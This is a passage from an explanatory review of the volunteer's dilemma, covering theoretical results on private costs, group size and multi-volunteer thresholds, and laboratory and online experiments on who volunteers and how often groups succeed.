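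Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, prove that when costs are unequal and private, the average payoff per person never falls as the group grows, whatever a person's own cost, even if the group's chance of success does. A household with a cost below the cutoff calls and gets 10 minus its cost, while one with a higher cost waits and gets, on average, 10 minus the cutoff. Because the cutoff falls as the group grows, households with high costs gain and the others lose nothing. In the limit, everybody does as well as a single player with the lowest possible cost would do alone. Nöldeke and Peña cite a similar 2002 result by Johnson, in which benefits are private as well as costs.

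Private costs therefore benefit the members of a large group, but not necessarily a victim outside the game. In the example with narrow costs, the victim's chance of help falls from 75% to 57%.

### Unknown numbers and cautious players

A bystander may also not know how many others are present. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, summarises Hillenbrand and Winter's (2018) result that people volunteer more when the possible group sizes are more spread out around the same average.

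Suppose a household's cost of calling is half its benefit from a call being made. If it knows there are eight households on the street, it calls with probability 0.09. If it thinks there are either two or fourteen, with equal chances, it calls with probability 0.14, because the possibility of a small group raises the risk that nobody else will call by more than the possibility of a large group lowers it. The chance that at least one household calls also rises, but only from 55% to 57%. A household that thinks it is at least 50% likely to be alone should always call.

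Guha's own model concerns people who dislike ambiguity, meaning situations where they cannot tell how likely the outcomes are. She assumes that a share of the population fears the worst and acts as though nobody else will volunteer. These people always volunteer, since b − c is greater than zero. The rest calculate their average payoff as before and know roughly how many cautious people to expect.

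When the cost of volunteering is one tenth of the benefit and 20% of people are cautious, Guha finds that the calculating players volunteer with probability 0.875 in pairs, 0.16 in groups of five, and never in groups of six or more. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from under 1% in pairs to about 3% in groups of four. It is zero in groups of five or more, because at least one member will be cautious.

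That last step assumes that exactly 20% of the group is cautious. If each person independently has a 20% chance of being cautious, a group of five contains no cautious member about a third of the time. Groups of up to eleven fail exactly as often as in Diekmann's game, because the calculating players volunteer just enough less to offset the cautious ones. From twelve members on, the calculating players stop volunteering and the failure rate drops, from 6.9% at twelve to 1.2% at twenty. So the probability of success still eventually rises towards one, but more slowly and from a larger group size than in Guha's version.

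Guha's evidence that cautious people are common is also weaker than it looks. She cites shares ranging from about 5% in a German sample to 53% in an experiment on dividing money. But in studies of how people divide money, "maximin" usually means caring about whoever ends up worst off, which a person can do without expecting the worst for herself. People who always volunteer would produce the same pattern, whatever their motive. She argues that caution explains the pattern better than altruism because altruists should give up when the cost outweighs their satisfaction in helping, while cautious people volunteer at any cost below the benefit.

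She also reports two other models that change the players' psychology. If people try one option at random and stick with whichever gives the higher payoff, success rises with group size. If people feel guilty about not volunteering, an individual's chance of volunteering may rise with group size over some range, making guilt the only exception here to the decline in individual volunteering.

### When one volunteer is not enough

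Now suppose that the electricity company sends out a crew only after two households have reported the fault. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed games of this kind in 1984, and Nöldeke and Peña have since worked out how group size affects them.

When two volunteers are required, everyone doing nothing is an equilibrium, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, because a household that calls alone bears the cost and stays in the dark. This holds however much they would all gain from the light. A call changes the outcome, and so is worthwhile, only if exactly one other household calls. The probability of that is zero if the others never call or always call, and highest somewhere in between.

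Suppose four households each gain 10 if at least two of them call, and calling costs 2. In one equilibrium nobody calls. In two others all four call at the same rate, either about 0.08 or about 0.69. The lower rate is unstable because if it slips a little below 0.08, calling is no longer worthwhile and the rate sinks to zero, and if it rises a little above, it climbs to 0.69. Nöldeke and Peña therefore concentrate on the higher-rate equilibrium, which is also the best for the players. In that equilibrium four households get their two calls 91% of the time, but eight get them only 81% of the time. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the individual's rate and the group's chance of success always fall as the group grows.

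If the cost is higher, adding one household can reduce the chance of success to zero. With a cost of 4.5, three households still get their light back 73% of the time. A household needs at least a 45% chance that its call makes the difference to justify that cost. With four households, that chance is never above 44%, however often the others call, so nobody calls. In an example from Nöldeke and Peña, where the task takes six volunteers and the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the chance of success falls to zero once the group has more than 22 members. If the cost is low enough, the chance of success instead approaches a limit above zero as the group grows.

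Some tasks need a certain share of the group to take part, rather than a fixed number of people. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies such tasks when each member's cost is private and the group has an organisation that can ask members to take part. As the group grows without limit, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how fast the required share shrinks.

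The table sets out how each change affects the equilibria described above.

| Assumption | Effect on the individual | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, known costs, paid in full; one volunteer is enough | Volunteers less often as the group grows | Success falls towards 1 − c/b |
| Unequal, known costs, everyone randomises | Lower cost means volunteering less often | Adding a player lowers success; the equilibrium may not exist |
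| Unequal, known costs, risk-dominant equilibrium | Cheapest player always acts, others never | Always succeeds |
| Volunteers split the cost equally | Volunteers more often, but still less as the group grows | Success is higher, but still falls with size |
| Each of k volunteers pays cᵏ | Volunteers less often as the group grows | Success rises if c is below about 0.15, falls and then rises up to about 0.35, and falls above that |
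| Private costs | Volunteers only below a cutoff, which drops as the group grows | Success may rise or fall; the average payoff never falls |
| Unknown group size | Volunteers more often | Success is slightly higher in the example above |
| Some people always volunteer | Others volunteer less, and in large groups never | Success may fall at first, then rises towards one |
| Two or more volunteers needed | Volunteers less often as the group grows, or never | Success falls with size and may drop to zero |

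## Laboratory tests of group size

The game predicts that individuals volunteer less in larger groups and that larger groups fail more often. Experimenters have tested both predictions by having people in groups of different sizes decide simultaneously, usually with the same known cost for everyone. Ginzburg notes that the first prediction has usually held up but the second has not. In the two experiments with the most participants, however, even the first held weakly or not at all.

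### The first tests

Diekmann published his own test in 1986. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, list it among the studies that mostly found less individual volunteering in larger groups. In 1993, Murnighan, Kim and Metzger described situations to students, who knew that no money would be paid out, and asked what they would do. According to Kopányi-Peuker, the students' willingness to volunteer fell steadily with group size in some scenarios but not in others.

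In *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, Franzen (1995) gave each of 203 people a questionnaire about a single decision with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 50 or 100 co-players, then sorted them into groups and paid them according to the result. Volunteering declined with group size overall, though not at every step, and people volunteered more often than the symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts.

Franzen also ran three other one-shot games. Group size made no difference to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, a game in which holding out pays unless too many others do the same. Larger groups did cooperate less in the assurance game, where cooperating pays only if others cooperate too, so his subjects became less cooperative in larger groups in some games but not in others.

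His data are much less informative about whether groups succeed. Filling one group of each size requires 199 people, so his 203 subjects could hardly have formed more than one group of 101. Conclusions about large groups therefore have to come from individual rates of volunteering. Those rates are enough to contradict the theory, because a little extra volunteering makes a large group much more likely to succeed. If only 5% of people volunteer, a group of 101 fails less than 1% of the time.

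### Twenty rounds in groups of two to twelve

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, gave their subjects more chance to learn by having them play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Everyone in a group received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2. Having a volunteer was therefore worth 0.8 to each player, and the cost-benefit ratio was one quarter.

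Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But the share of groups without a volunteer also fell as groups grew, whereas the equilibrium predicts a rise from 6% in pairs to 22% in groups of twelve.

Bland, in *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, re-analysed the data and found that average volunteering rates were closer to 50% than the equilibrium rates. In groups of six or more, where the equilibrium rates are all below 25%, people therefore volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, since Bland's notes on the data list only one session with groups of nine and one with groups of twelve. People in the same session can influence each other over 20 rounds, so each of these sessions is closer to a single observation than to dozens of independent ones.

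### Quantal response equilibrium

Goeree and his co-authors explain the result with a theory that allows for imperfect choices. In a Nash equilibrium, players always take the better option, however small the difference in payoff. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose the better option more often than the worse one, and they do so more reliably as the difference in payoff grows. They also correctly expect the other players to behave this way.

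Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, had already applied the idea to the volunteer's dilemma. At the mixed equilibrium, volunteering and not volunteering have the same expected payoff, so noisy players would choose each option half the time. They will therefore move away from the equilibrium unless its volunteering rate is one half.

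The experiment's payoffs show where they end up. If every other player volunteers with probability p, volunteering is better than waiting by

0.8 × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.2

The expected gain from volunteering is the benefit a volunteer secures, multiplied by the chance that nobody else would have secured it, minus the cost of volunteering. In the usual version of the model, the odds of volunteering are e raised to the power of this gain times a precision parameter, λ. When λ is zero, people choose at random. As λ grows without limit, their choices approach the Nash equilibrium.

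For a group of twelve the Nash rate is 0.12. If everyone volunteered at that rate, volunteering and not volunteering would have equal expected payoffs, and noisy players would volunteer half the time. But if half of them did, someone else would almost certainly volunteer, and a further volunteer would waste 0.2. The equilibrium rate for noisy players is in between, at about 0.20. At that rate there is a 9% chance that none of the other eleven volunteers, so volunteering gains 0.07 on average and costs 0.2, a loss of 0.13. With λ at 11, the odds against volunteering are then about four to one, which gives the same rate of about 0.20.

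Goeree and colleagues estimated λ at 11.0 from all five group sizes together, and Bland obtained 11.1 with a different statistical method. The table compares the fitted volunteering rates with the Nash rates and shows the chance that no one volunteers under each.

| Group size | Nash volunteering rate | Fitted volunteering rate | Nobody volunteers, Nash | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
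| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 22% | 7% |

Groups of three have the same rate in both columns because their Nash rate is exactly one half. Noise lowers volunteering in smaller groups and raises it in larger ones. The fitted chance of failure rises slightly from pairs to groups of three and then falls, while the Nash chance keeps rising with group size.

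In the Nash equilibrium the volunteering rate falls towards zero as the group grows, but with noisy players it levels off above zero. Someone who volunteers needlessly loses at most the cost of 0.2, so with λ at 11 the odds against volunteering never exceed nine to one. At least a tenth of people therefore volunteer however large the group is, and a group of a hundred would have no volunteers less than once in ten thousand attempts.

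A single noise parameter fits the data from five group sizes reasonably well, and Goeree and Holt had worked out the direction of the effect twelve years before the experiment appeared. But they define noise broadly, including distraction and miscalculation as well as motives the experimenter does not observe, such as altruism or a sense of fairness. The model therefore doesn't distinguish people who volunteer by mistake from those who volunteer out of kindness. Its fit provides little evidence about why people volunteer more often than the payoffs justify, and whether they would do so elsewhere depends partly on the reason.

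### People who keep volunteering

Even if everyone in the experiment had the same probability of volunteering, individuals would differ a little by chance. In groups of six, for instance, a person with a 31% chance of volunteering each round would volunteer about six times in 20 rounds, and most people would volunteer between four and eight times. Goeree and colleagues found much more variation than this, which suggests that some people were persistently more inclined to volunteer than others.

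They tried two ways of building such differences into the model. In one, people differ in how much satisfaction, or "warm glow", they get from volunteering. In the other, they differ in how much they dislike finding that somebody else has also volunteered. Bland's estimates of the two versions give similar average rates of volunteering, about 0.41 in groups of three and between 0.17 and 0.20 in groups of twelve. In the second version, randomly formed groups have no volunteer 21% of the time with three members and 11% with twelve, so the decline in failure does not depend on everyone being alike.

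Persistent differences between people do not by themselves contradict the Nash equilibrium, since its rate can describe a population in which some people always volunteer and others never do. The outcome in a large, randomly drawn group depends on the average rate, which was higher than the equilibrium predicts. The differences matter when groups are not formed at random, because a group with a habitual volunteer will nearly always succeed, while a group of people who habitually wait will often fail, whatever its size.

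### One decision in groups of up to 103

Kopányi-Peuker had 648 subjects play the game once, after an unrelated experiment on predicting asset prices. She linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia over the internet to form the large groups. Each subject knew the exact group size, answered questions to check that they understood the rules, and had two minutes to decide. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8.

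| Cost | Group size | Equilibrium rate | Observed rate | Number of groups | Groups with a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 euros | 3 | 29% | 31% | 33 | 67% |
| 5 euros | 15 | 5% | 20% | 6 | all |
| 5 euros | 39 | 2% | 23% | 1 | all |
| 5 euros | 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 1 | all |
| 8 euros | 3 | 11% | 20% | 32 | 41% |
| 8 euros | 15 | 2% | 11% | 6 | all |
| 8 euros | 39 | 0.6% | 23% | 1 | all |
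| 8 euros | 92 | 0.2% | 18% | 1 | all |

The equilibrium is accurate only for groups of three at the lower cost. It predicts an average of less than one volunteer in the group of 103, where about 22 people volunteered. At the lower cost, the individual rate of volunteering dropped between groups of 3 and 15 and then stayed level rather than continuing to fall. At the higher cost, it was twice as high in the group of 39 as in groups of 15. The drop and the increase are both statistically weak, each with a probability of about 8% of arising by chance. Raising the cost from 5 to 8 euros clearly reduced volunteering only in groups of three.

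All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. If people had played the equilibrium, the chance that all six groups of 15 would succeed was about 2% at the lower cost and less than one in ten thousand at the higher. Some of this was luck, however. With 11% of people volunteering, a group of 15 still fails about 17% of the time, so the six groups at the higher cost had only about a one-in-three chance of all succeeding. The two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so individual volunteering rates are better evidence than whether those groups succeeded. At those rates, failure in groups of that size is extremely unlikely.

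The extra volunteers were expensive, but failure would have cost the group far more. In groups of 15 at the higher cost of volunteering, people earned about 9.1 euros on average, compared with 2 euros in the equilibrium.

Kopányi-Peuker (2019), the published version of the study, compares the results with quantal response equilibrium and with procedural rationality, the rule of trying each option once and keeping whichever paid more. Volunteering always pays b − c, so waiting does worse only if nobody else volunteered at the time. The share of people who end up volunteering therefore satisfies

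p = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This equation does not include the cost, which fits the lack of a clear cost effect in the larger groups but not the effect in groups of three. The predicted rates of volunteering are 38% in groups of 3, 13% in groups of 15, 7% in groups of 39 and 3% in groups of 100. The predicted chance that nobody volunteers falls with group size, as it did in the experiment, but people in the two largest groups volunteered several times more often than predicted.

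Quantal response equilibrium also fits these numbers poorly if the noise is the same across group sizes and costs. If the noise is set so that 22% of people volunteer in very large groups when the cost is 5 euros, the model predicts 41% in groups of three at that cost, where the observed rate was 31%. In very large groups at a cost of 8 euros it predicts 12%, where the observed rates were 23% and 18%. The model correctly predicts that the rate levels off as groups grow, but it predicts a stronger response to cost than Kopányi-Peuker found.

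She also asked people about their reasons. Volunteers agreed more strongly that they had wanted to secure some earnings for themselves than that they had wanted to make everybody better off. Non-volunteers mostly said they had expected others to volunteer. Her subjects weren't paid for accurate answers, and people may rationalize their choices afterwards, but the answers fit the idea that some people volunteer out of caution. They may have preferred a guaranteed 2 or 5 euros to gambling that a stranger would volunteer.

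Women volunteered more often than men, and economics students less often than others. Economics students made up 67% of the participants in Amsterdam and 18% in Valencia, which accounts for most of the difference in volunteering between the two cities. Such differences in recruitment also complicate comparisons between experiments, because a laboratory that recruits mostly economics students will probably find volunteering rates closer to the equilibrium.

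Kopányi-Peuker's subjects had no chance to learn the equilibrium rate, and she suggests that repetition might reduce the extra volunteering. But the subjects of Goeree and colleagues, who played 20 rounds, still volunteered enough that larger groups failed less often.

### Online teams of up to 400

In *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020) report a larger test on clickworker.de, a German website where people do short tasks for small payments. Without mentioning an experiment, they posted an ordinary job that paid 0.90 euros for rating 30 online comments for tone and hate speech. Afterwards they told the workers that each team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anyone on the team agreed, every member would get a 0.90 euro bonus. Workers did not know whether a teammate had already agreed.

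The task is a volunteer's dilemma with private costs, since it took some people much longer than others. The theory of that version also predicts less volunteering in larger teams. The researchers randomly assigned people to teams of 3, 30 or 300. They told half the teams their exact size and gave the other half a range, such as 200 to 400. In 2025 Hillenbrand and colleagues reported a second experiment with 1,754 workers in teams of known size, in which they also asked each worker how likely it was that somebody else in the team would volunteer.

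| Team size | Volunteered in 2020 study, exact size known | Volunteered in 2020 study, range known | Average estimate in 2025 study that another member would volunteer | Actual chance in 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.5% | 52.2% | 61% | 76% |
| 30 | 53.9% | 53.5% | 70% | 100% |
| 300 | 53.9% | 53.6% | 71% | 100% |

Team size did not affect volunteering, and rates in the second experiment ranged from 51% to 55%. Knowing the exact size also made no difference, although the theory predicts more volunteering when workers do not know it. The workers had paid attention to the instructions, since 93% of those in the second experiment could recall their team's size.

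Workers in teams also responded to the chance to free ride. Another 388 workers, who form the comparison group in both papers, decided only for themselves. Of those who would get the 0.90 euros only by doing the work, 68.4% agreed to do it, compared with 27.1% of those who would get nothing extra. The rate for people in teams fell in between. Moving from working alone to a team of three reduced volunteering by about 15 percentage points, but a team a hundred times larger reduced it no further.

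The 27.1% who would do the work for nothing are a serious problem for the game as an explanation. If about a quarter of people volunteer regardless, the chance that a team of 30 contains no other volunteer is roughly one in ten thousand. Nobody else should then have any financial reason to volunteer, and the volunteering rate should drop to about 27%, but it was twice that.

The workers' beliefs account for part of the gap. On average they greatly underestimated how likely a teammate in a large team was to volunteer, and their estimates were almost the same for teams of 30 and 300. But they did the reverse of free riding, since each extra percentage point of confidence that a teammate would volunteer went with a 0.5-point increase in their own chance of volunteering.

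Hillenbrand and colleagues think this suggests that people want to do what they believe their co-workers are doing, perhaps to avoid seeming lazy to the employer or to themselves. The causation could also run the other way, because a person who has decided to help may assume that others will too. The researchers asked half the workers to give their estimate before deciding and half after, and the order made little difference. But they acknowledge that they did not vary beliefs independently and cannot rule out other influences.

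They suspected that the purpose of the work mattered, since the ratings were for research on hate speech. In a further experiment with 338 workers, they told some that their extra ratings would be used and others that theirs would not. When the ratings would be used, 72.7% volunteered in teams of 3 and 64.1% in teams of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the ratings would not be used, 71.9% and 55.1% volunteered, a statistically significant difference. Volunteering was therefore lower in the larger team both times, by 9 and 17 points. With only about 85 people in each of the four conditions, those drops are too similar to establish that purpose removes the effect of team size.

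### Known payoffs and small stakes

Participants in all these experiments know from the rules that somebody needs to volunteer and that one volunteer is enough. Nobody has to work out whether there is a problem, so the experiments cannot detect pluralistic ignorance. A large group has an advantage in the laboratory because it probably contains someone willing to volunteer, but this may help little outside the laboratory if the group's members are all looking to one another to decide whether help is needed.

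The players are also the only people who benefit, and they do not see anyone in distress. Kopányi-Peuker makes this point about her own results, which do not reproduce the bystander effect. Her subjects faced a neutrally worded task rather than an emergency.

The low stakes are another limit of these experiments. People in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment could lose at most 8 euros by volunteering needlessly, and the online workers lost about a quarter of an hour. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make more errors when they lose less by making them, gives some idea of how much the stakes might matter. If every payoff in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues were ten times larger and people's noise stayed the same, the volunteering rate in groups of twelve would fall from 0.20 to 0.13, close to the Nash rate. The chance that nobody volunteers would then rise from 7% in pairs to 20%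 in groups of twelve, almost exactly as Diekmann's theory predicts.

That calculation assumes that the extra volunteering comes from errors or from motives that money can outweigh. If people volunteer because they think it is right, larger stakes could just as well increase it. Experiments with prizes of a few euros cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

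## Laboratory tests with unequal or shared costs

In most of the group-size experiments everyone faced the same cost, so no member stood out as the one to act. Real groups often include someone who can act at a lower cost than the others, and volunteers can sometimes share the work. Experimenters have tested both cases, and their results mainly concern who bears the cost.

### Unequal costs in pairs

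In his 1993 experiment, Diekmann recruited 328 students in a University of Mannheim cafeteria and randomly assigned each to one of ten versions of the game. Each student made one decision on a questionnaire that showed every player's payoffs. Having a volunteer was worth 100 points to each player, and volunteering cost between 10 and 80 points. Diekmann told the students that 100 points would earn them 10 German marks, about 6 US dollars. He excluded 27 students who could not work out their own earnings from the choices they expected the others to make.

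The table compares the remaining 301 students with the mixed equilibrium in which everybody randomises.

| Group size | Own cost | Other players' costs | Students | Equilibrium rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 33 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 29 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 39 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 32 | 90% | 19% |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 32 | 20% | 84% |
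| 2 | 80 | 20 | 27 | 80% | 7% |
| 5 | 50 | all 50 | 25 | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 40 | all 50 | 27 | 1% | 30% |
| 5 | 50 | one 40, three 50 | 27 | 20% | 56% |

In all three kinds of unequal pair, the player with the lower cost volunteered more often, the opposite of what happens in equilibrium. Students whose own cost was 50 volunteered 61% of the time when their partner's cost was also 50, 45% when it was 40, and 19% when it was 10. In equilibrium, their rate should have risen from 50% to 90% as their partner's cost fell.

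The equilibrium is much better at predicting how often a pair has no volunteer than at predicting who volunteers. At the rates the students chose, randomly matched pairs with costs of 20 and 80 would have had no volunteer about 15% of the time, against 16% in equilibrium. The figures are 18% and 20% for costs of 40 and 50, and 4% and 5% for costs of 10 and 50. A pair with costs of 20 and 80 would spend an average of 68 points on volunteering in equilibrium, but only about 23 at the students' rates, because the student with the lower cost did nearly all the volunteering.

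Kawagoe and colleagues point out that these pairs are hypothetical. The questionnaire described a game with real partners, but Diekmann never matched his subjects with one another. The samples are also small, so the gap between 67% and 45% in the pairs with the most similar costs could be due to chance. The gaps in the other two kinds of pair are far too large for that.

### A contrary result in groups of five

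When one player in a group of five had a cost of 40 and the other four had a cost of 50, the player with the lower cost volunteered 30% of the time and the others 56%. The mixed equilibrium also has the lower-cost player volunteering less often, but both rates are far above the predicted ones. Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, since he had not seen so much volunteering in his three earlier experiments with equal costs. But the same students made unremarkable choices in the prisoner's dilemmas later in the questionnaire, so they do not seem to have been unusually cooperative.

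This was also a weak test of whether a low-cost member stands out in a larger group, because it used only the smallest of the three cost differences. A group with one member whose cost was 10 and four whose cost was 50 would have been more informative.

Low-cost players volunteered 67% of the time in pairs and 30% in groups of five, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If everyone expected the low-cost player to act, group size should not affect her choice. Diekmann took the drop as a sign that diffusion of responsibility occurs even when one player can volunteer at a lower cost than the rest.

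### Known and unknown costs

Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, had 144 students at Loyola Marymount University play 24 rounds each, in pairs or in groups of six, with new partners every round. Everyone in a group received a dollar if at least one member volunteered. Volunteering cost each student either 20 or 60 cents in a given round. In groups of six with unequal costs, three members had the lower cost and three had the higher. Five of the ten sessions told students the costs in their group, and the other five told them only their own cost and how the others' costs were drawn. After each round students learned whether anyone had volunteered, but not how many had.

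The rates in brackets are for the equilibrium Healy and Pate call more intuitive, in which high-cost players volunteer only when there are no low-cost players.

| Own cost | Others' costs | Pairs | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | all 20 | 51% (80%) | 26% (28%) |
| 60 cents | all 60 | 37% (40%) | 21% (10%) |
| 20 cents | some or all 60 | 92% (100%) | 53% (55%) |
| 60 cents | some or all 20 | 16% (0%) | 7% (0%) |
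| 20 cents | unknown | 78% (100%) | 60% (55%) |
| 60 cents | unknown | 36% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

Students with low costs volunteered more often than students with high costs in every comparison. The other players' costs mattered almost as much. A student with a cost of 20 cents volunteered 51% of the time when her partner's cost was also 20 cents, and 92% of the time when it was 60 cents. Her own payoffs were the same in both cases, but her partner's higher cost made it plain that she should be the one to act.

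As a result, unequal pairs did better than pairs in which both players had low costs. At the rates in the table, an unequal pair fails about 7% of the time and a pair with two low costs about 24% of the time. Similarly, groups of six fail about 8% of the time when half the members have high costs and 17% when nobody does. Replacing three low-cost members with high-cost ones would make a group more reliable, because the remaining three know that they are the ones expected to volunteer.

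Students volunteered 46.5% of the time when they did not know the others' costs, compared with 37.5% when they did. The increase is in the direction Weesie's analysis predicts, but groups gained nothing from it, because low-cost players who met each other both volunteered and high-cost players volunteered when a lower-cost partner was about to. Students who knew the costs earned about $2.40 more per session, where average earnings were about $20.

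Each combination of group size and information was tested in only two or three sessions, so comparisons between them are uncertain. The published accounts also differ on the payoff without a volunteer, which Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, give as 20 cents and the later paper gives as zero. This difference would change the predicted rates but not the comparisons between players.

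Costs had much less effect on the online workers described in the previous section. Before they decided, Hillenbrand and colleagues told them how long the first batch of comments had taken them and others. A worker's time on the first batch predicted her time on the second well, so slow workers knew that volunteering would take them longer than most, but this had a negligible effect on whether they volunteered. Time may be a poor measure of cost here, since a slow worker may also be a conscientious one. In Healy and Pate's game, by contrast, the cost was a sum of money printed next to the benefit, and one was three times the other.

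People may ignore small differences in cost, even in the laboratory. Healy and Pate cite an experiment by Hillenbrand and Winter in which people were no more likely to volunteer at a cost of 4 euros than at a cost of 5, for a benefit of 10.

### Which theory predicts the volunteer

Diekmann thought that the low-cost player volunteers because the equilibrium in which she does so is risk-dominant, or safer under uncertainty. Kawagoe and colleagues tested this explanation in 2016 experiments at Chuo University in Japan. Volunteering cost some players 200 yen and others 400. In six of the nine versions of the game, the high-cost players also gained more than the low-cost players if somebody volunteered. The low-cost player had the lower cost-benefit ratio in all nine, so the equilibrium in which she volunteers was risk-dominant.

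| Players | Benefit to low-cost and high-cost players, in yen | Low-cost players who volunteered | High-cost players who volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low, one high | 600 and 600 | 87% | 13% |
| One low, two high | 1,000 and 1,000 | 75% | 38% |
| Two low, one high | 1,000 and 1,000 | 54% | 23% |
| One low, one high | 600 and 1,000 | 80% | 40% |
| One low, one high | 350 and 600 | 33% | 47% |
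| One low, two high | 1,000 and 1,800 | 33% | 54% |
| One low, two high | 600 and 1,000 | 33% | 46% |
| Two low, one high | 1,000 and 1,800 | 50% | 62% |
| Two low, one high | 600 and 1,000 | 45% | 50% |

With equal benefits, low-cost players volunteered far more often in all three versions. When the high-cost players stood to gain more, low-cost players volunteered more often in only one of six versions. Each version had 10 to 15 groups, so several of the individual differences are weak evidence, but the pattern across all nine versions is hard to reconcile with risk dominance. People may look for someone who is obviously better placed instead of comparing ratios of cost to benefit, and a player who pays 200 to gain 350 is not obviously better placed than one who pays 400 to gain 600.

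The mixed equilibrium also predicted behavior poorly. In the version with two players and equal benefits, it predicts that the low-cost player will volunteer 33% of the time and the high-cost player 67%, but the observed rates were 87% and 13%.

Kawagoe and colleagues then statistically compared how well several theories fitted their own data and Diekmann's. One theory assumed that people dislike ending up with more or less than others, and another that they think only a step or two ahead. Quantal response equilibrium, the theory of noisy choice that Goeree and colleagues used, fitted both data sets best. Adding a dislike of inequality to this theory barely improved the fit.

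The two-player versions show why it helps to allow for noise in people's choices. In the pair with benefits of 600 each, the low-cost player could secure 400 by volunteering, while waiting was worth only 80 on average because her partner seldom volunteered. The high-cost player could secure 200 by volunteering and expect 520 from waiting. Either player would lose 320 on average by choosing wrongly, and few did. In the pair with benefits of 350 and 600, volunteering was worth 150 to the low-cost player and waiting 163, while both were worth 200 to the high-cost player. When the options are worth nearly the same, people should choose almost at random, and they roughly did.

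But the theory cannot explain why 15 of the 27 high-cost players in Diekmann's groups of five volunteered, because no amount of noise can produce a rate above one half. If more than half of them volunteered, the chance that a high-cost player's three high-cost partners all waited would be below one in eight. Volunteering would cost her half the benefit and would rarely be needed, so it would pay less than waiting, and noisy players choose the worse option less than half the time. The true rate might have been just under one half, but that would require nearly random choice, which does not fit the volunteering rates of 95% and 7% in the pairs.

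The theory also does not explain where people's expectations come from. It assumes that these are correct, yet most of these subjects played a given game once, with strangers, and still expected that a partner with a cost of 10 would probably volunteer. Kawagoe and colleagues concede that no single theory explains all the data and that the decisions of low-cost players need closer study.

### Splitting the bill

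Weesie and Franzen tested their model of shared costs with questionnaires mailed to 850 students at the University of Berne. Of these students, 465 returned them with every control question answered correctly. The benefit was always 100 points. The cost was 40 or 80 points, and either each volunteer bore it in full or the volunteers split it equally. Equilibrium rates are again in brackets.

| Cost | Group size | Each volunteer pays in full | Volunteers split the cost |
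|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 46% (60%) | 66% (75%) |
| 40 | 4 | 24% (26%) | 41% (40%) |
| 40 | 8 | 24% (12%) | 22% (20%) |
| 80 | 2 | 21% (20%) | 53% (33%) |
| 80 | 4 | 18% (7%) | 25% (13%) |
| 80 | 8 | 15% (3%) | 29% (6%) |

Sharing the cost raised volunteering in five of the six comparisons and on average doubled the odds that a student volunteered. A higher cost lowered volunteering. The model predicted both effects, but its predicted rates differed from the observed ones by far more than chance would explain. When Weesie and Franzen allowed for dislike of risk, the model fit better, but they still had to reject it. Students in pairs volunteered more often than those in larger groups, while groups of four and eight did not differ reliably.

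The model's largest errors came when volunteers split a cost of 80. For a selfish player, sharing the cost only reduces the loss from volunteering when someone else has too. The extra volunteers may have thought it fairer to bear part of the cost than all of it, or may have wanted to join in, as the online workers seem to have.

At these individual rates, sharing the cost would raise the success of a group of eight from 73% to 94% when the cost is 80, but would make little difference when it is 40, since such groups already succeed nearly 90% of the time. Students who return a questionnaire may be more helpful than those who do not, so the rates are probably somewhat high. This bias affects the comparison between the two rules less, because Weesie and Franzen assigned the questionnaire versions at random.

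### Being asked and being expected to agree

A group can also single out one member when everyone's costs are equal. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, studied tasks that everyone would rather leave to a colleague and that do little for a career, such as writing a report or serving on a committee. They found that women volunteered for these tasks more often than men, were asked more often, and said yes more often.

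According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary with the same title, the participants included 536 university students and 212 other people in the United States. The researchers also used records from a large public university where, according to the summary, the chair of the faculty senate emailed all 3,271 faculty members each year to ask for committee volunteers.

The experiments suggest that women volunteer more, and are asked more often, because of a shared belief that they will volunteer, rather than because they care more about the group or because of how people feel about women. The belief makes women more likely to act and men less likely, and it leads both to direct their requests to women. Mapping Ignorance's *Women accept more requests for tasks with low promotability. Why?* describes this belief as the main cause and reports that a test for greater altruism towards one sex found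 no difference. Babcock and colleagues more cautiously call such beliefs "an important driver" of the differences.

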